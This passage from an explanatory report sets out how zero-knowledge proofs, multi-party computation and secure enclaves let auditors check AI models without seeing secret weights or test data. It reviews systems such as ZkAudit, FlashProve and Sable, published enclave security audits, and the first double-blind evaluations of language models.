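
A commitment works like a sealed envelope. The insurer could make one with a hash function, which turns data of any size into a short fingerprint. The insurer would append a long random number to its six decisions, hash the result, and publish the fingerprint. It could later open the commitment by revealing the decisions and the random number, and anyone could recompute the fingerprint to check that it matches.

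A good commitment is binding, which means that the insurer cannot find a different set of decisions that fits the published fingerprint. It is also hiding, which means that the fingerprint reveals nothing about the decisions. Hiding requires the random number. Six yes-or-no decisions have only 64 possible combinations, so without the random number anyone could hash all 64 and see which one matches.

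For large data, the owner can hash each record to get a fingerprint, then keep hashing the fingerprints in pairs until only one remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree. To show that one record belongs to a committed set of about a million, the owner needs to supply only that record and 20 fingerprints.

### How a zero-knowledge proof works

Opening a commitment reveals the data, which the audited party wants to avoid. A zero-knowledge proof lets that party show that the data has some property without opening the commitment. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) writes the statement as *C*(*x*, *w*) = *y*, where *C* is the computation, *x* the public input, *w* the secret input and *y* the public output. The prover shows that it knows a *w* for which the equation holds.

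Such a proof must have three properties. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement. Soundness means that a cheating prover cannot convince the verifier of a false one, except with negligible probability. Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of the statement. As with multi-party computation, the formal test is whether a simulator can produce a convincing fake without the secret. The simulator has an advantage that real provers lack, such as access to the verifier's random challenges in advance, so real provers cannot use the same method to forge proofs.

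To build a proof, the prover records every intermediate value of the computation and the equations that connect them. To prove that *c* is the larger of *a* and *b*, for example, the prover shows that (*c* − *a*)(*c* − *b*) = 0, so *c* equals one of them, and that neither *c* − *a* nor *c* − *b* is negative. For a function such as GELU, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a table of correct pairs.

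Checking all these equations one by one would take the verifier as long as the computation itself, and would expose the values. The prover instead commits to the values and combines the equations into a claim that two polynomials are identical. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree on at most *d* points. If the verifier compares them at a random point from a field of size *p*, a false claim passes with probability at most *d*/*p*. With a degree of one million and a field of 2<sup>128</sup> numbers, that is less than 1 in 10<sup>32</sup>. The prover must commit before it learns the point, because otherwise it could choose different polynomials that agree there.

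In an interactive proof, the verifier sends these random challenges as the proof proceeds. The Fiat–Shamir heuristic removes this interaction by having the prover compute each challenge as a hash of everything it has committed to so far. The prover cannot predict a challenge until those commitments are fixed. The resulting proof is a file that anyone can check at any time without contacting the prover.

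### An audit by proof

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues built a system called ZkAudit around these tools. An audit has five steps.

1. The company commits to its training data.
2. It trains the model, commits to the final weights, and publishes proofs that the training produced those weights from that data. Public random numbers set the order of the training examples, so the company can't choose an order that suits it.
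3. The auditor sends a function to compute on the data, the weights or both.
4. The company computes the function and publishes the answer with another proof. This proof also covers the hashing of the weights, which shows that they are the ones from step 2.
5. The auditor, or anyone else, verifies the proofs.

Because the commitments come first, the company cannot adjust its model after it sees the question.

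ZkAudit handled small models, and the largest image classifier was a full-size MobileNet v2, a network of about 3.5 million parameters designed for phones. Proving one training step on one image took between 47.5 and 328.3 seconds, depending on the numerical precision. Checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds. The proofs require whole-number arithmetic, which lowered accuracy on three image datasets by only 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points compared with ordinary training.

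Waiwitlikhit and colleagues also priced several audits.

| Question | Data | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Where does an item rank in the recommendations, to within 5%? | Film ratings | $0.42 |
| The same question, to within 1% | Film ratings | $10.59 |
| Do any training images resemble a copyright holder's work? | 1,020 flower images | $108 |
| How would the recommendations change if the training had been different? | Film ratings | $8,456 |

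A check on the demographic make-up of the training data would cost the same as the copyright audit. The last audit in the table is expensive because the company must prove two training runs. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues compare its price with the $13 million average cost of a financial audit for an S&P 500 company. The comparison is generous, since a film recommender trained on 900,188 ratings is much simpler than a large company's accounts. The costs of proving training are also estimates. The researchers trained the models in full but calculated the cost of a complete set of proofs instead of producing one.

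ZkAudit hides the weights and the data but reveals the model's architecture, because the verifier has to know which equations the hidden values should satisfy. Companies that treat their architectures as trade secrets may object. ZkAudit also does not protect against data that someone manipulated before the company committed to it.

### Proofs for large language models

Proving a computation takes far longer than doing it. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), this is partly because AI chips are fastest at 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, whereas proofs use numbers of 31 to about 256 bits. The prover also has to record and commit to a huge number of intermediate values. Proving one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model uses about 2.9 terabytes of graphics memory in total, and it fits on an 80-gigabyte chip only because the software handles one layer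 at a time.

Speeds have nevertheless risen quickly. In 2024, the zkLLM system needed 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. A year later, *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, proved the output of the much smaller GPT-2 without a graphics chip. Two systems from late 2026 are considerably faster: Sable, from the company MoonMath.ai, and FlashProve, from Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). The table converts the published results into tokens per second and adds two other systems that Xia and colleagues list.

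| System | Model | Parameters | Tokens proved per second | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Not specified | 13 billion | 2.6 | One A100 graphics chip |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | 124 million | 1.5 | Server processor |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | 270 million | 1.4 | Server processor |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 53 | One H100 graphics chip |
| Sable | Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 44 | One RTX PRO 6000 graphics chip |
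| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion, about 17 billion active per token | 110 | One H100 graphics chip |

The systems differ in security level, input length and numerical precision, so small differences between them mean little. The improvement since 2024 is too large for those factors to explain.

FlashProve is the most relevant to audits of commercial models, because it handles a very large model and keeps the weights secret. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that the provider first spends about 39 minutes committing to the weights, and that this one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to verify. Proving takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally.

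At this speed, a test of 1,000 multiple-choice questions would take about two and a half hours to prove on one chip, if each question filled the 1,024-token limit. The same test would take about 32 hours with multi-party computation, at the rate projected for a 70-billion-parameter model. However, multi-party computation would hide the questions from the company, which would see all of them in the FlashProve test.

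By default, each FlashProve proof confirms a single token, the model's top choice after the given text. This is enough for a multiple-choice answer. According to *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), an optional setting checks every token of a longer reply against a looser standard. FlashProve does not check whether the provider cut a reply short.

Sable's proofs cover the whole reply, including the stopping rule and any random sampling of tokens. Proving 4,096 tokens costs about 6.4 cents, and the verifier needs about 19 seconds on one processor core. But the proofs are not zero-knowledge, and each leaks a little about the weights. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal the weights completely. Sable therefore suits only models with public weights, where an auditor may want to know whether a hosting company ran the model it advertises.

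Errors in a prover or verifier could undermine these guarantees. Anthropic's team used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to prove that FlashProve's protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. As Pogorelec notes, the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match, and someone still has to compare them by hand.

### Whole numbers and floating-point numbers

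Companies normally run language models with floating-point numbers, which are rounded at every step. The results can change slightly depending on the software and the number of requests the chip handles at once. A proof needs a computation with exactly one correct result, so Sable and FlashProve replace the model with a version that uses whole numbers.

The whole-number version of a model sometimes predicts a different next token than the ordinary version. In tests on Wikipedia text, Sable's top choice differed from the ordinary model's at 13.7% of positions, and FlashProve's differed at 6.8% and 9.4% on two sets of text. Sable's test scores changed less. Its version of Qwen2.5 scored 81.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 83.2% for the original. An auditor can rely on the proof only if the company also serves the whole-number version to its customers. Solberg shows that this is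 feasible with software that, when handling 32 requests at once, generates text at 79% of the speed of a common 8-bit version.

Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that such a proof covers a stand-in for the model customers use. If the provider keeps serving the floating-point model, the two versions will sometimes produce different replies, and an honest provider will then be unable to prove the replies it served. A failed proof also leaks information, because whether it fails depends on hidden calculations.

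Song proposes committing to the model as deployed and checking random samples of its floating-point computations, allowing for normal rounding. If a fraction *σ* of the computation is bad, *k* samples miss all of it with probability (1 − *σ*)<sup>*k*</sup>. For *σ* = 0.5 and *k* = 105, that is 2<sup>−105</sup>. A provider that tried 2<sup>64</sup> times would escape detection with a probability of at most 2<sup>−41</sup>.

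The weakness of this approach is that, at the default setting, a provider could skip almost half of the computation on every reply and still pass. Lowering the limit on skipped computation to 10% makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much work. Song defends the loose default by arguing that the usual ways of saving money, such as switching to a smaller model, make far more than half of the computation incorrect. That may be true of a provider cutting costs, but an audited company might want to change only a few answers. In the prototype, one proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took about 450 seconds.

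### Proofs about training

Proofs of training are less developed. Xia and colleagues report that for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving one step of lightweight fine-tuning takes 122 to 249 seconds on an A100 GPU, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At 249 seconds per step, proving a 1,000-step run would take about 69 hours.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) avoids this cost by proving only that a committed model reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor chooses. The amount of computation does not depend on how long the training lasted. For a 13-billion-parameter model and 512 tokens, proving would take an estimated 131 seconds on an A100, and checking the proof would take less than half a second. The researchers added up timings of individual operations on synthetic data, so a complete run might be slower. The proof does not show which data the company trained on, so it cannot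 replace ZkAudit's training proof in a copyright audit.

### When to use a proof and when to compute jointly

A proof is the better choice when only the audited party has secrets. If the insurer held both the decisions and the group labels, it could commit to them and prove that the gap exceeds 0.1. The auditor would not need to take part in the computation, and a court or a journalist could check the same proof years later. Multi-party computation gives outsiders no such evidence, because the participants could have worked together to fake the record of their messages.

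In the actual example, the agency will not show the insurer the group labels, so the insurer cannot compute the gap or prove it. Similarly, a company cannot prove how its chatbot answers confidential test questions that the company is not allowed to see. Such audits need multi-party computation or a secure enclave.

Speed alone is a poor reason to choose between multi-party computation and zero-knowledge proofs. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (February 2026) presented a check based on multi-party computation that was about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge method of the time on one pass of Llama-2-7B. However, the check gave weaker guarantees, and the comparison predates FlashProve.

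Auditors can also combine the methods. The insurer and the agency could each publish a commitment to its data before the audit, and the joint computation could verify that the data they enter matches it. Without this step, the authentication tags would catch changes during the computation but would not stop the insurer from entering a set of decisions prepared specially for the audit.

For the six claims, the auditor can verify that the agreed function gave the output "yes" when applied to the decisions and group labels that match the two published commitments. This does not show that the committed records are real or that the insurer treats new claims the same way.

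## How do secure enclaves do the same work, and whom must the parties trust?

With a secure enclave, the parties send their data to a single computer, which calculates on it in readable form and releases only the answer. The computer takes the place of the honest intermediary, and the parties check its hardware and software before sending any data. Enclaves are much faster than multi-party computation, but the secrecy of everyone's data depends on how well that one computer is protected.

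### From the chip to a signed report

Trask and colleagues describe how the manufacturer of an enclave-capable processor burns unique secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses these numbers to derive a private key for signing statements and a public key that anyone can use to check its signatures. The manufacturer publishes certificates for the public keys, so outsiders can tell a genuine chip from software that imitates one.

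Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key to encrypt the enclave's memory, and it destroys the key when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever it writes to disk. The machine's operator can still copy the memory or the disk, but can't read the copy without keys that no software outside the enclave can obtain.

Early enclaves, such as Intel's SGX, protected a single program. Newer ones, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, attribute SGX's limited adoption to difficult programming, poor compatibility and slow performance. Intel now plans to phase out SGX in favour of TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. Ordinary AI software runs in the newer enclaves without changes,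 but the parties must also trust a whole operating system.

Encryption alone does not show what the enclave will do with the data. So as the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next before handing over control, from the firmware through the operating system to the application. The chip collects these hashes, called measurements, in a report and signs it. This process is called attestation.

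An attacker might save a genuine report and present it again later. To prevent this, the auditor sends a nonce, a random number used only once, and the chip includes it in the signed report. The enclave also creates a new pair of keys at startup and puts the public key in the report. The auditor uses this key to set up an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave. Each party checks the signature, the nonce and the measurements for itself, and sends its data only if everything matches.

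### Why measurements need inspectable source code

Suppose someone changed the threshold in the insurer's audit from 0.1 to 0.5. The program would then output "no" instead of "yes", because the gap is 1/3. The altered program would have a different measurement, but the auditor would notice only if it knew the correct one. If the auditor accepted a measurement from the insurer without checking it, attestation would prove that the enclave was running a specific program, but not what that program did.

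The auditor therefore needs to read the source code and link it to the measurement. A reproducible build makes this link because anyone who compiles the source in the prescribed way gets the same file, bit for bit, and so the same measurement. Ordinary builds often produce differing files because they include details such as the time of compilation. An auditor without the necessary skills can ask someone else to rebuild the software. Trask and colleagues point out that one honest rebuilder who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substituted program.

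Full reproducibility is still rare. Trask and colleagues used Google's Confidential Space. Its operating system has open source code and published measurements, but outsiders cannot reproduce individual builds because the build process uses private signing keys. The researchers also relied on Google's services to sign and verify the attestation report, even though Google owned the model under test.

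The software must also block other ways of reaching the protected data. Trask and colleagues recommend an operating system without remote login and applications that cannot send messages freely. Schambach and colleagues warn that administrators of Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing cloud software, can often open a command line inside a protected virtual machine. They propose giving decryption keys only to the attested application and disabling the functions that copy its memory.

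A company may not want to show the auditor all of its code for running the model. Trask and colleagues propose letting the company redact parts of the code, while the enclave checks that the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list. None of those functions can send data out, so the hidden code cannot leak the auditor's questions. The check does not show that the hidden code runs the model as the company claims.

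### The insurer's audit in an enclave

The audit from the earlier sections would proceed as follows.

1. The insurer, the agency and the auditor agree on a short program. It waits for two columns of data, compares the two approval rates, sends one bit to the auditor and shuts down. Each of them builds the program and notes its measurement.
2. A cloud provider starts an enclave with this program.
3. Each of the three sends a nonce, receives a signed report and checks it.
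4. The insurer sends its decisions (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0) and the agency sends the group labels (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) over encrypted connections.
5. The enclave calculates 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, signs the answer "yes" with its startup key and sends it to the auditor.

The enclave uses no shares or triples, and its program could be a few lines of ordinary code. The insurer takes no part in the calculation, so it cannot flip the answer, but it can still send false decisions, as it can with multi-party computation. The cloud provider can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over the result.

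With secret shares, the records stay private as long as the insurer and the agency do not combine their shares. An enclave instead requires the parties to trust the chip maker, the firmware, the software and the security of the building.

The parties must trust the chip maker to keep its certification keys safe and not to certify fake chips. They also depend on the company's lowest-level firmware, which is closed-source, so nobody outside the company can rebuild it. Trask and colleagues consider this risk limited because all users of the hardware run the same firmware, so an operator cannot install a special version for one victim, and because the auditor can reject outdated versions.

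It matters who hosts the enclave because the host has physical access to the machine. The cloud provider in the example has little reason to help the insurer. If the insurer ran the enclave in its own data centre, the agency's records would be on a machine controlled by the party with the strongest motive to read them. *Fast Networks for High-Performance Distributed Trust* (2025) gives this as a reason to prefer multi-party computation in some cases, since the host may be able to bypass the enclave's protections and access the other parties' data.

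### Joining processors and GPUs

Large AI models run on GPUs (graphics processing units), so the protected environment must include them. NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs have a confidential mode for this purpose. The processor's enclave and the GPU set up a shared key and encrypt everything that passes between them. Servers with several of NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs also encrypt the links between the GPUs.

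The GPU needs its own attestation. Software in the processor's enclave sends it a nonce, and the GPU returns a signed report on its firmware and settings. The verifier checks that NVIDIA's certificates lead to the signing key, that NVIDIA has not revoked them, and that the measurements match NVIDIA's published reference values. Schambach and colleagues timed the attestation of an Intel processor and an H200 GPU at about 1.16 seconds. Their pre-production test machine skipped some of the checks, but the delay would be negligible in an audit even if it were several times longer. More importantly, the parties now have to trust two chip makers.

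Estimates of the slowdown vary widely. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) found a small loss of throughput, the amount of text a system generates per second. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) measured a larger loss on the same type of GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested the newer B200 with both standard and tuned software.

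| Source | Hardware and model | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | 4–8% lower throughput |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100; 7 and 30 billion parameters | 15.0% and 17.5% lower throughput |
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200; 8 billion parameters | 35–74% longer delay between tokens |
| Asad and Grunseid, standard software | One B200; 8 billion parameters | 34–39% lower throughput |
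| Asad and Grunseid, tuned software | Four or eight B200s; 229 billion parameters | About 1.5% or 3% lower throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid, training | Eight B200s; 41 and 43 billion parameters | 10–13% |

Wang and colleagues themselves report gaps of 17.7% and 21.1%, because they divide by the protected system's lower throughput. The first token also arrived 21.8% and 27.8% later. They advise operators of similar systems to plan for 15–25% spare capacity.

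Asad and Grunseid's measurements help explain the spread. The GPU calculates as fast as before, but each command from the processor takes about 12 microseconds longer. In one test, the software sent about 185 commands per step of text generation, and each step took 6.79 milliseconds instead of 4.51. Bundling the commands removes most of this delay. Larger batches also help, because they spread the delay over more text. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, so their tuned results are best read as what specialists can achieve.

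Enclaves add relatively more overhead to short answers, which suit multi-party computation. In Asad and Grunseid's tests with eight GPUs, the overhead was 14.4% for replies of 256 tokens and between about 1% and 4% for replies of 2,048 tokens. Even if an enclave doubled the normal running time of a 70-billion-parameter model, the earlier test of 1,000 single-token answers would take a few minutes, compared with about 32 hours under multi-party computation.

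Model size is also less of an obstacle. Asad and Grunseid ran a model with 397 billion parameters on one eight-GPU server, with penalties of 1.9% to 11.1%. The largest commercial models need several servers, and the tests did not cover the encrypted traffic between them.

### The security record

The most detailed public account of software faults in an AI enclave is Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*. WhatsApp's owner, Meta, built a system that summarises users' encrypted messages inside enclaves running on AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs, so that Meta cannot read them. Trail of Bits, a security firm, audited the system before launch and found 28 issues, eight of them of high severity.

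Several of these were gaps in attestation. The system loaded some settings after taking the measurements, so an insider at Meta could have added malicious code without changing the report. Meta now restricts what the settings can contain. The measurements also left out data that describes the machine's hardware to the operating system, and a new startup program now checks that data. WhatsApp's software accepted the patch level reported by the firmware, which compromised firmware could falsify. It now reads the patch level from a certificate signed by AMD.

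The reports also lacked a nonce, so an attacker who broke into an enclave once could have reused its report indefinitely to impersonate a secure server. Meta now ties every report to a single connection.

Meta fixed 16 of the issues fully and four partly before launch. It left the other eight unfixed, all of low or informational severity, and explained why. Trail of Bits concluded that the faults were in the implementation, not the idea of enclaves, but that other systems were likely to repeat them. A new audit platform would need a similar review before anyone entrusted it with weights or test questions.

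Research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, reported in SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), found that a common attestation protocol confirms which software a server runs but not where the server is. Users may therefore not be connected to the machine they checked. The team tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the encrypted connection, and none solved the problem. WhatsApp's system was among those affected.

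The chip makers' own code also has faults. Google and Intel spent five months in 2025 examining two functions of TDX. They found five vulnerabilities, which Intel has patched, and 35 other weaknesses or possible improvements, according to Neowin's *On Windows Patch day, Google helped Intel improve a major security feature*.

Researchers have also broken the guarantees of enclaves on current hardware. Vendors do not promise protection against everyone with physical access to the machine. AMD (2025) wrote in a security bulletin that physical attacks were outside the scope of SEV-SNP and that it planned no fix for the attack the bulletin described. In *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, AMD again called a flaw that required physical access out of scope, but it issued fixes as an extra precaution.

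Intel (2025) takes a similar position and advises anyone relying on an enclave to find out how well the site is guarded. Platform owners can help by showing during attestation which machines they control. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that this position also applies to its newer server processors. An audit's security design therefore includes locks, cameras and the choice of host.

Some weaknesses can be exploited without physical access. In *TDXRay* (2026), Intel responded to one such finding by saying that the software inside the enclave can prevent the leak if its developers follow Intel's guidelines. The auditor then has to check whether they did.

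Repairs take time to reach every machine. After fixing a flaw, Intel publishes new reference data so that attestation can identify machines without the update. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* lists a 21st round of repairs, which began on 10 February 2026. The new data becomes the default only a year later. An auditor who keeps the default setting could therefore accept a machine with a publicly known flaw for up to twelve months, but can avoid this by requesting the new data as soon as it appears.

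### Enclaves compared with multi-party computation

*ORQ* (2025) describes enclaves as having the lowest overhead and the greatest risks, and multi-party computation as a middle ground between enclaves and homomorphic encryption, which is much slower.

| | Multi-party computation | Secure enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Speed with a large language model | Seconds to hours per token | Usually less than twice the normal time |
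| Necessary trust | Enough of the computing parties do not collude | Chip makers, host and all software inside |
| Evidence for outsiders | None, since the parties could fake their messages | A signed report and answer |
| If one machine is compromised | The attacker gets one set of shares | The attacker may get all the data |

Long after the audit, a court that has the enclave's source code, signed report and signed answer can still check that the agreed program produced the "yes". But if the chip's signing key leaks, a forger could produce equally convincing reports. The original report then proves little unless someone can show that it existed before the leak, for instance because the auditor published it at the time of the audit.

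Neither method can recover data that has already escaped. If an attacker reads a model's weights from an enclave, a software update protects only future secrets. Parties that hold secret shares can respond to a single break-in by replacing their shares without changing the secret. In the earlier example, the insurer held 40 and the agency 62, which add up to 1 modulo 101. If the insurer adds 10 and the agency subtracts 10, they hold 50 and 52, which still represent 1. An attacker who stole the old 40 and later steals the new 52 learns nothing from the pair. This protection works only if the parties refresh the shares before the attacker has a complete set from the same period.

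### Designs that combine both

Some systems use cryptography to limit what a compromised enclave can reveal. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes Google's design for collecting statistics from Android phones. Each phone encrypts its data so that the server can add up the encrypted values and decrypt only the total, with random noise added. This happens inside an enclave, which proves that the server runs the published code. The individual values remain encrypted even if the enclave fails. The method suits an audit that needs only totals, such as complaints per region, but it cannot run a language model.

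*TAMI-MPC* (2026) gives the enclave a smaller role. The enclave prepares random numbers for the parties, much like the dealer who hands out Beaver's triples, and never receives their data. The parties then run the model on secret shares outside the enclave. An attacker who compromises the enclave during that stage learns neither side's secrets, but the enclave must be secure while it prepares the numbers, because they mask the parties' messages.

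*TeeDAO* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) keeps secret shares in enclaves of different types, so that a flaw in one type exposes only some of the shares. The messaging service Signal already protects its users' recovery secrets this way, with enclaves at several cloud providers. TeeDAO adds joint computation on the shares, refreshes them regularly and removes machines whose attestation is no longer valid. It slowed most calculations by less than 10%, and machine learning by up to 18%, compared with the same multi-party computation alone. These slowdowns come on top of the large overhead of the multi-party computation itself.

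### Rival firms and distrustful states

Rival firms will often find an enclave acceptable. Most already trust Intel, AMD and NVIDIA chips with their own business data, and they can choose a cloud provider that doesn't compete with them. A leak would be costly, but contracts and courts offer some remedy. Multi-party computation is the better choice if one of the firms would have to host the enclave, or if the query is a simple statistic that takes only seconds to compute on secret shares.

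Two states that distrust each other have more reason to avoid enclaves. One may suspect that the other could compel a chip maker to hand over keys, and neither could sue for damages. Guards from both countries could watch the machine at a neutral site, which would protect against physical tampering but not against a compromised chip. With multi-party computation, each state can run its part on hardware it chose and software it inspected. The method works for comparing inventories or counting training runs, but it is too slow for long tests of a large language model.

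TeeDAO does not solve the problem by itself, although its prototype combines Intel's SGX and TDX with CSV, from the Chinese chip maker Hygon. The design tolerates *t* compromised machines out of 3*t* + 1, and any *t* + 1 sets of shares reveal the secrets. With four machines, two sets are enough, so each state could control only one machine, and the other two would have to belong to separate parties that would not help either state. A state that distrusts Intel would also have to count SGX and TDX as a single point of failure, which would leave the prototype with only two independent technologies.

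## What have enclave audits of AI models achieved so far?

Between 2024 and 2026, enclave audits of AI models went from a trial run with public material to a test of a commercial model with unpublished questions. Separate organisations can now agree on a computation and run it together in an enclave, but there is less evidence that the enclave would keep their secrets from a partner determined to get them.

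In March 2024, shortly before the first trial, *TRUCE* (2024) proposed running private benchmarks in enclaves. It noted that NVIDIA's confidential GPUs had removed an old obstacle, the small size of the protected memory.

### A rehearsal with public data

OpenMined ran the first trial in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report that Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a small public language model from 2019, as a stand-in for its own secret models. The institute supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions and answers, in place of a confidential test.

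Each organisation ran a server that held its real asset and a mock version in the same format. A researcher wrote the evaluation code using only the mock versions, then submitted it with rules for its inputs, its outputs and the conditions for running it. Staff at both organisations read and signed the code. The two servers then sent the real model and data over encrypted connections to an enclave on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The enclave, which combined an AMD processor with an NVIDIA H100 GPU, ran the code, sent the results only to the researcher who had started the job, and shut down.

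With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the assets, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, or about 4% of the total. Beers and Toner say the same run took under two hours. The team had also planned to judge the pilot by how long each organisation needed to get internal approval, which would have been more useful to future auditors, but they published only the length of the call.

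Because both assets were public, the pilot could not show whether Anthropic would trust the arrangement with valuable weights. The pilot also hid less information than a real audit would need to, since Anthropic could read the institute's evaluation code and the researcher could see the model's whole architecture.

Beers and Toner wrote that the basic research problems were solved and that large models would require only engineering, though a lot of it. The pilot's own team, however, listed a problem that still needed research. A large model needs many protected GPUs, and an observer might learn something about the model from the timing of the messages between them.

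### A test result that users can check

An audit result is of little use to customers if they cannot tell whether the service they use runs the audited model. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) presents a three-stage system that links the audit result to the service.

1. **Preparation.** If the model is too large for the enclave, the provider has an enclave compress it by storing each weight with fewer digits. The enclave signs a statement that links the hashes of the full and compressed versions.
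2. **Audit.** The provider sends its encrypted model to a fresh enclave, and the auditor sends its encrypted code and test data. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off area that keeps either side's code from tampering with the rest of the system. It then signs a single overall result, together with the hashes of the model, code and data, and publishes this statement in a public log.
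3. **Use.** The enclave that serves customers compares the hash of its model with the log and stops if they differ. A user sends an encrypted prompt and gets back a reply with a signed statement that links the prompt, the reply, the model and the audit result.

A user who receives a harmful reply can show the signed statement to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use the same kind of record in court after an accident to prove that an audited model was controlling the car.

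One prototype audit ran without a GPU on Nitro Enclaves, the enclave technology of Amazon's cloud division AWS. It tested Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per weight, on 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks.

| | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | GPU, no enclave, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to knowledge questions | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
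| Similarity of summaries to reference texts | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |

By these figures, the enclave cost about 48 times as much per token as the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues give a factor of 21.7, but that matches the ratio for an ordinary processor without an enclave. Most of the extra cost comes from working without a GPU. The enclave itself reduced speed by only about 10%, but it roughly doubled the price because it required renting a larger machine. Enclaves that include GPUs avoid most of this expense.

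The compressed model answered 51.4% of the knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the full version, which also ran with different settings. The gap matters because Schnabl and colleagues would let a provider serve the full model and rely on the audit of the compressed one as an approximation. The signed statement proves that one version came from the other, but not that they behave alike. Faster hardware would not solve this problem by itself, but a provider can avoid it by serving exactly the version that the auditor tested.

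The parties also have to trust Amazon, which supplies the enclave technology and the machines. Schnabl and colleagues note that an auditor could repeat the test on enclaves from several makers, so users could choose whose signature to trust. But every additional enclave would hold the model and the test data, and a flaw in any one could leak both. The prototype did not test this risk because its model and benchmarks were public.

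### The first double-blind test of a commercial model

On 27 August 2026, Isaac and colleagues announced the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary model, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whose weights are secret. *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that two organisations tested the model in turn. AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, went first, using unpublished prompts from MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then used its own private prompts to try to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore's context.

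MLCommons had already used the same Google service, Confidential Space, to evaluate encrypted medical-imaging models. The new element was testing a commercial language model on another organisation's closed benchmark.

The technical paper, *Double Blind Evals*, sets out a procedure in seven steps. OpenMined's software PySyft coordinates them.

1. The model's owner gathers the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator gathers its test questions and evaluation code. Both confirm that they want to go ahead.
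2. One of them starts an enclave, usually at a cloud provider, and pays for it. This party can switch the enclave off but gains no other privilege.
3. Each side asks the enclave for a signed report on its software.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, each side can upload an invented model or benchmark for the other to practise on. They can skip this step if a standard interface is enough.
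5. Each side uploads its real assets and its code, with secret passages blacked out if necessary.
6. Each side reads the visible part of the other's code, along with a signed assurance that the hidden passages use only approved functions. It then approves or rejects the code.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and releases the result to one or both of them, as they have agreed.

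The pilot used a single machine in Google's cloud, with an Intel processor and one H100 GPU. Google's model-serving software ran Gemini inside the enclave. It exchanged data with the other programs there through a local channel instead of a network connection.

AVERI's prompts, which no model had ever processed, came from the reserve set of AILuminate, MLCommons' benchmark for harmful replies. They covered cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm, violent crime, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The prompts' suppliers worked under strict confidentiality terms, and MLCommons did not share the prompts widely even within the working groups that defined the hazards, which included AVERI representatives.

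AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted Gemini's replies, and its staff graded the replies. The evaluators therefore saw individual replies, although the general design would send them only overall scores. An enclave also can't attest to human grading. A signed report can show which software produced the replies, but the public has to trust that AVERI's staff graded them consistently.

Trask and colleagues do not report Gemini's score, the number of prompts or the running time, and they give the benchmark's version as 1.0 in one place and 1.4 in another. Their figure for the computing overhead, less than 5%, comes from a 2023 NVIDIA article, not from the pilot itself. The 2024 trial also relied on a published figure of less than 5%. Later measurements on protected GPUs vary so widely that the NVIDIA figure is a poor guide to the pilot's overhead.

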